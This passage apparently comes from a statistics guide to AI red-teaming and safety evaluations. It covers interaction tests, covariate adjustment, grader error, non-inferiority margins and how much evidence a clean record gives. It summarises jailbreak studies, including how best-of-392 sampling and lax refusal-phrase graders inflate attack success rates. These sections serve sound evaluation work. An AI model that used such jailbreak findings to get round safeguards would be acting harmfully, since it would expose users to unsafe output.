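Correcting for multiple comparisons can also change which differences are significant in large samples. Chandrahas used the evalci library to reanalyse published scores for nine language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After Holm's correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. A normal approximation gives them uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03, so all three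 would have looked significant without the correction.

All three have the same corrected p-value of 0.065 because Holm's method never gives a larger p-value a smaller corrected one. Correcting for only the eight neighbouring pairs would have given the same result, since the other differences were clear enough to pass Holm's test first, which left only these three to correct for. The individual answers were not public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models' results as independent. A paired test on those answers would probably have more power and might separate some of these models.

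### Significant for one attack type but not another

Finding that B is significantly worse than A on role play but not on direct requests does not show that role play is B's particular weakness, because B may be almost as far behind A on direct requests. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Attia and colleagues trained on poetry, improved by 10 points on 150 idioms with one ordering of the answer options (p = 0.008) and by 8 points with another (p = 0.073). The two improvements differ by three idioms, which is no reason to think that the ordering changed the effect of the training.

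It is common for a difference between two AI systems to be significant for one attack type but not the other, even when the true difference is the same for both. If each test has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the difference, exactly one of them will be significant half the time.

The right test compares the two differences directly. With estimated differences d₁ and d₂ between the systems on two attack types, the interaction test is

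z = (d₁ − d₂) / √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

If B is 25 points worse on one type and 10 points worse on the other, each with a standard error of 10 points, the separate p-values are 0.012 and 0.32. The interaction test gives z = 1.06 and a p-value of 0.29, so there is little evidence that B's deficit differs between the types.

Interaction tests need far more data than overall comparisons. If the attempts are split evenly between two attack types, the standard error of d₁ − d₂ is twice that of the overall difference, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall difference takes four times as many attempts. In the running example, B is 20 points worse on role play and 25 points worse on multi-turn attacks. The 95 per cent interval for the gap between these differences runs from about −53 to 63 points, so 60 attempts are far too few to show whether B's disadvantage depends on the attack type. Partial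 pooling gives steadier estimates for each type but doesn't make up for the lack of data.

The answer also depends on the scale used to compare the systems. The logistic regression fitted earlier has no interaction term, so its odds ratio is the same for every attack type, but its predicted differences in failure rates range from 0 to 24 percentage points. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about whether B is especially weak against some attack types because one compares odds ratios and the other compares percentage-point differences.

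## Reporting an adjusted comparison in a safety evaluation

Readers can judge an analyst's choice of covariates, test and scale only if the evaluation report states it, and many reports omit much simpler facts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and attempts. None of the disclosures described how strongly failures were correlated across related attempts, so readers could not tell how much independent evidence the attempts provided. Kaur calls the review preliminary. One of the nine documents, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, dates from 2023, so recent disclosures may be better.

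An exact count can still be ambiguous. The Claude 2 card reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. The rate per response is the one that matters in deployment, because users receive individual responses.

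Academic evaluations often give more detail. Bonás and colleagues ran paired tests and published every model's failure rate, and Ford and colleagues gave intervals that allow for differences between prompts. AISI reported 6 completions in 10 attempts against 3 in 10, which at least lets readers run a test themselves. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three models on the same 50 requests and gave rates that let readers recover the counts. They say they do not claim statistical significance for the differences.

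### Guidance from NIST and the FDA

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary guidelines, in January 2026 as an initial public draft open for comment until 31 March. It still appears to be a draft. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers statistical analysis and uncertainty, and distinguishes randomness in a model's responses from variation between test items. It also suggests that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. Item-level results would have let Chandrahas run paired tests on the MMLU scores.

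The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July, still links to the initial draft of AI 800-2. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every system, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It does not cover red-teaming, agent evaluations or the interpretation of results. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft, about studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task. These studies can randomise people, so clinical trial methods should apply to them more easily than to red-teaming.

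The FDA, the US drug regulator, gives the most detailed official advice on adjustment in *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), which is final but not binding. The FDA accepts an unadjusted primary analysis. It advises companies that adjust to specify the procedure before anyone sees comparative results, and to choose the covariates they expect to predict the outcome best, using earlier studies if possible. They should generally include any covariate they used to stratify the randomisation, and make sure the standard error allows for that stratification.

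The FDA also wants companies to say whether they are estimating a conditional or a marginal effect. It accepts Mantel-Haenszel methods for a conditional effect assumed to be the same in every stratum, standardisation for a marginal effect, and permutation tests with covariate adjustment.

Evaluators of AI systems could adopt nearly all of this guidance, but two parts need care. The guidance says adjustment has minimal impact on the type-I error rate. That is reasonable for trials with hundreds of patients, but in the earlier simulation of 50 patients and six covariates, two common methods had type-I error rates of 17 and 18 per cent. The guidance sets no numerical limit on covariates and tells companies that plan to use many to discuss this with the agency's reviewers. AI evaluators rarely have such a reviewer, so they should publish a dated plan or give it to a third party before the first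 attempt. The guidance also excludes confounding in non-randomised trials, so it does not cover evaluations in which red-teamers choose their own targets.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Adjustment cannot make two attack success rates comparable if they measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison: the underlying quantities must be comparable, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

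A published comparison of two attack methods failed the first condition because one method could choose the best of 392 responses to each request while the other had only one. The reported success rates were 89 and 31 per cent respectively. Extra tries can raise the success rate even without an attack method. Llama 2 7B complied with 31 per cent of 160 supposedly harmful requests when asked once. When the researchers sampled 50 responses to each request at a more random setting and counted a request as successful if any response complied, the rate was 83 per cent, although they also used a different grader.

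Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of tries can also reverse a ranking. One attack method led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 points when each could produce at most five candidate responses. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

The definition of success can matter even more. Across 50 requests and three models, one attack method succeeded in 96 per cent of cases when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as harmful, but in only 2.7 per cent when a language model judged whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. For one of the models, 31 of 50 responses had merely translated the request back into English. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a similar problem with the requests. Of ten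 "harmful" requests about political activities in one study, only one would clearly have broken the policy it was meant to test.

#### Grading errors that differ between systems

Using the same grader for both systems is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose the grader catches a share t of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe responses. If a system's true failure rate is α, its expected observed rate is

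t · α + f · (1 − α)

In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, two systems each fail half the time and the grader is 80 per cent accurate on both, yet it reports average failure rates of 46 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second. This happens if the grader marks as failures 76 per cent of the first system's real failures (t) and 16 per cent of its non-failures (f), and 90 and 30 per cent for the second system.

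With 30 attempts per system, a test at the 5 per cent level would find a difference between these equally safe systems about 19 per cent of the time. With 300 attempts each, it would find one about 93 per cent of the time, because a larger sample measures the grader's bias more precisely. Shuffling the labels does not help, because the grader scores the two systems differently.

For example, two graders often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Evaluators should therefore have people check a random sample of each system's responses and report the grader's errors separately for each system. With good estimates of t and f, they can correct an observed rate by subtracting f and dividing by t − f, but the interval has to account for the uncertainty in both estimates.

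| Difference between the two sets of results | Can covariate adjustment repair it? | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More hard attacks on one system, by chance | Yes | Adjust for attack type |
| Red-teamers chose which system to attack | Only if the covariates capture how they chose | Assign attacks at random |
| More tries per attack on one system | No | Compare the same number of tries |
| Different graders or definitions of failure | No | Score all saved transcripts again with one grader |
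| One grader with different error rates for each system | No | Check a sample by hand and correct the rates |

### Planning and running the comparison

A sound adjusted comparison depends mostly on decisions that evaluators make before the first attempt.

1. State the claim and the unit of analysis. A usable claim might be that B fails more often than A, averaged over equal numbers of direct requests, role plays and multi-turn attacks, with one try per attack. Evaluators should add whether it covers only these attacks or others of the same kind, and how large a difference would matter. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial and not a hundred.

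2. Pair or stratify. If both systems can receive the same prompts, pair them. Otherwise, assign attacks at random within each attack type. In the running example, this would have given each system ten multi-turn attacks instead of 8 and 12. If attempts share templates, it is better to add templates than to repeat the same ones.

3. Name one or two covariates. Attack type or any other feature used to stratify the assignment comes first. Logs from an older system can show whether a second covariate predicts failure well enough to be worth including. The plan should list the categories, because merging two of them later is another chance to pick a favourable result.

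4. Choose the test from the design and the expected number of failures, using the table below.

5. Simulate the test's false positive rate and power on the planned design, and change the test or the design if either is unacceptable.

6. Run the evaluation as planned. Use fixed model versions and settings, mix the two systems' attempts in random order, and hide from the graders which system produced each response. Decide in advance how to score timeouts and partial refusals. Do not stop early because the result looks significant.

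7. Report the adjusted and unadjusted results together, with failures and attempts for each system in each stratum. List every departure from the plan, and publish the scores for individual attempts if it is safe to do so.

| Design | Test | Estimate to report with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same prompts, one run each | McNemar, mid-p | Difference in failure rates, Bonett-Price interval |
| Separate attempts, one or two categorical covariates | Mantel-Haenszel, or exact stratified if failures are few | Mantel-Haenszel risk difference |
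| Separate attempts, continuous or several covariates | Shuffled labels with an adjusted score | Standardised difference, leave-one-out standard error |
| Violations counted per episode | Shuffled whole episodes | Difference in average violations per episode |
| Several attempts per template or attacker | Shuffled whole clusters | Difference in failure rates, Bell-McCaffrey standard error |

These tests assume random assignment or pairing. If red-teamers chose their targets, shuffling within strata is probably the best available test for a few dozen attempts, but evaluators should describe the comparison as observational. Adjustment is hardly worthwhile when there are very few failures. With 30 attempts per system, Fisher's exact test cannot reach significance at the 5 per cent level unless there are at least six failures in total. Evaluators who expect fewer should plan to report an upper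 limit on each system's failure rate instead.

#### Checking the error rate in advance

For paired prompts, evaluators can calculate the error rate directly. Suppose systems A and B receive the same 30 prompts. If they are equally safe and disagree on 30 per cent of the prompts on average, the mid-p McNemar test would wrongly declare a difference 4.0 per cent of the time. If instead B alone fails on 25 per cent of prompts and A alone on 5 per cent, the test would detect the 20-point difference only 52 per cent of the time. Evaluators who find that too low can still add prompts.

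Other designs need simulation, which works the same way as for the Bayesian decision rules described earlier. Evaluators should include low failure rates in the simulations and count the runs in which the software fails. They should report the highest false positive rate they find, unless an exact proof already covers the test.

### A results paragraph for the running example

Suppose the evaluators in the running example had chosen the Mantel-Haenszel test before the first attempt. Their report could then summarise the results like this:

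> We randomly assigned 60 attacks to systems A and B, 30 to each, and ran each attack once. In our plan, attack type was the only covariate and the Mantel-Haenszel test was the primary analysis. A failed 6 times (20 per cent) and B 13 times (43 per cent), an unadjusted difference of 23 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.2 to 44). By chance, B received 12 of the 20 multi-turn attacks, the type that succeeded most often. After we adjusted for attack type, the difference was 15 points (95 per cent interval −5 to 36, p = 0.14). Given the number of failures of each type, the test has a false positive rate of 4.5 per cent. These results do not establish that B is less safe than A, but B's failure rate could plausibly be as much as 36 points higher. None of the 20 direct requests succeeded, which is compatible with an average success rate of up to 14 per cent for that type.

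The table of failures by attack type belongs directly below this paragraph. The unadjusted interval combines the two systems' Wilson intervals. The 4.5 per cent comes from shuffling the labels within each attack type and counting how often the Mantel-Haenszel test rejects.

Including the unadjusted result lets readers see that the estimate fell from 23 to 15 points, and the sentence about the multi-turn attacks explains why. If the two analyses lead to different decisions, the decision should follow the analysis named in the plan.

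### Why a non-significant result does not show equal safety

A p-value of 0.14 means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they are also compatible with a large one. The same problem arises when a system never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for p:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

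With no failures in 30 attempts, the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5 per cent. The Wilson interval given earlier reached about 11 per cent because it was two-sided. Two systems that each had no failures in 30 attempts could therefore have quite different failure rates.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 30 attempts | Attempts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
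| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 29,956 |

A clean record is even weaker evidence when the attempts are related. If the 30 attempts came from three templates, and each template either always worked or never did, the upper limit would be 63 per cent. Detecting a difference between two low rates is harder than putting a limit on one. Kaur calculates that a two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per system to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent.

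#### How much evidence a clean record provides

Kaur measures the evidence in a clean record with a likelihood ratio. It divides the chance of no failures at an unacceptable rate p_u by the chance at an acceptable rate p_s:

Λ = [ (1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s) ]ⁿ

A ratio Λ of 1 provides no evidence either way, and smaller values favour the acceptable rate. With 30 attempts, Λ is 0.20 for failure rates of 10 and 5 per cent, so a clean record is five times as likely at the lower rate. For rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, Λ is 0.86, which is hardly any evidence. With a benchmark of 520 prompts, Λ would fall to 0.07 for those rates, but it would still be 0.77 for rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. Safety benchmarks can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

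Kaur also argues that, at a 1 per cent failure rate, a clean record on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. A system with that rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence of a lower rate, though weaker evidence than no failures.

The same formula applies to skilled red-teaming if n counts whole campaigns and the two rates are the chances that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. Suppose, for illustration, that those chances are 90 and 10 per cent. One failed campaign then gives a ratio of 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts provide when the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. If the chances are 90 and 85 per cent, the ratio is only 0.67, because the campaign succeeds almost as often against acceptable systems. To estimate the first chance, evaluators need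 a positive control, a system already known to have the weakness. Without one, they can't tell whether a campaign failed because the system is safe or because the attack was weak.

None of these methods can show that a system with no observed failures would also withstand attacks that the evaluation did not include. Reweighting results to match deployment can correct the mix of tested attack types, but it cannot estimate the failure rate for an untested type.

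### Non-inferiority margins

A developer who wants to claim that a new system is no less safe than the old one has to reverse the burden of proof. A non-inferiority test starts from the null hypothesis that the new system is worse by at least some margin M:

p_new − p_old ≥ M

The evaluators reject this hypothesis if the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent interval for the difference lies below M. Running too few attempts widens the interval and makes the claim harder to support, whereas with an ordinary test it makes a finding of "no significant difference" more likely.

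If B is the new system in the running example, the adjusted upper limit is about 32 points. The evaluators could rule out only a margin larger than that, which would not be reassuring. The table gives the number of attempts each system needs, without adjustment, for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating non-inferiority when both truly fail 32 per cent of the time.

| Margin (percentage points) | Attempts per system |
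| --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 67 |
| 10 | 268 |
| 5 | 1,071 |

Adjusting for a covariate that explains a third of the variance would reduce these numbers by about a third. Pairing could reduce them further.

The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is tolerable, so evaluators have to set it before they see the results and explain it in terms of consequences. It should also suit the baseline failure rate, because a 10-point margin would allow a system that fails 2 per cent of the time to be replaced by one that fails nearly 12 per cent. It is better to compare each release with a fixed reference system than with the previous release, because four releases that are each within 5 points of the last could add almost 20 points to the failure rate.

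Grading errors are especially dangerous here because they tend to hide differences. If the grader has the same error rates on both systems, the observed difference is on average (t − f) times the true one, where t is the grader's true positive rate and f is its false positive rate. With t at 80 per cent and f at 10 per cent, a true difference of 12 points shrinks to 8.4 on average, which falls inside a 10-point margin. A standard error that is too small also makes an unsafe system more likely to pass.

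### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Testing at the usual 5 per cent level limits false alarms but not missed dangers. In the running example, a two-sided unadjusted test would miss a true difference of 20 against 43 per cent about 48 per cent of the time. If the evaluators care only whether B is worse, they could use a one-sided test at the 20 per cent level, which would miss the difference only about 12 per cent of the time. But if the systems were equally safe, this test would wrongly find B worse 20 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for the two-sided test.

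The better rule depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose B is as likely to be worse by that amount as to be equally safe, and a missed danger is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. The expected harm per comparison is then equivalent to about 2.4 false alarms under the usual rule and 0.7 under the looser one. The looser rule makes sense for screening, where the response to an alarm is more testing. It would be a poor basis for publicly claiming that a competitor's system is less safe.

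Kaur applies similar reasoning to the decision to release a system with a clean record. If releasing an unsafe system costs L times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the system is unsafe were O₀ before testing, release is justified only if

Λ ≤ 1 / (L · O₀)

With L = 100 and even odds, Λ must be 0.01 or less. Reaching that threshold takes 915 attempts with no failures to distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from 0.5 per cent, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 0.05 per cent. A developer and a regulator may disagree about both L and O₀. If the evaluation plan states the values it uses, each can check whether the result would still justify release under their own values.
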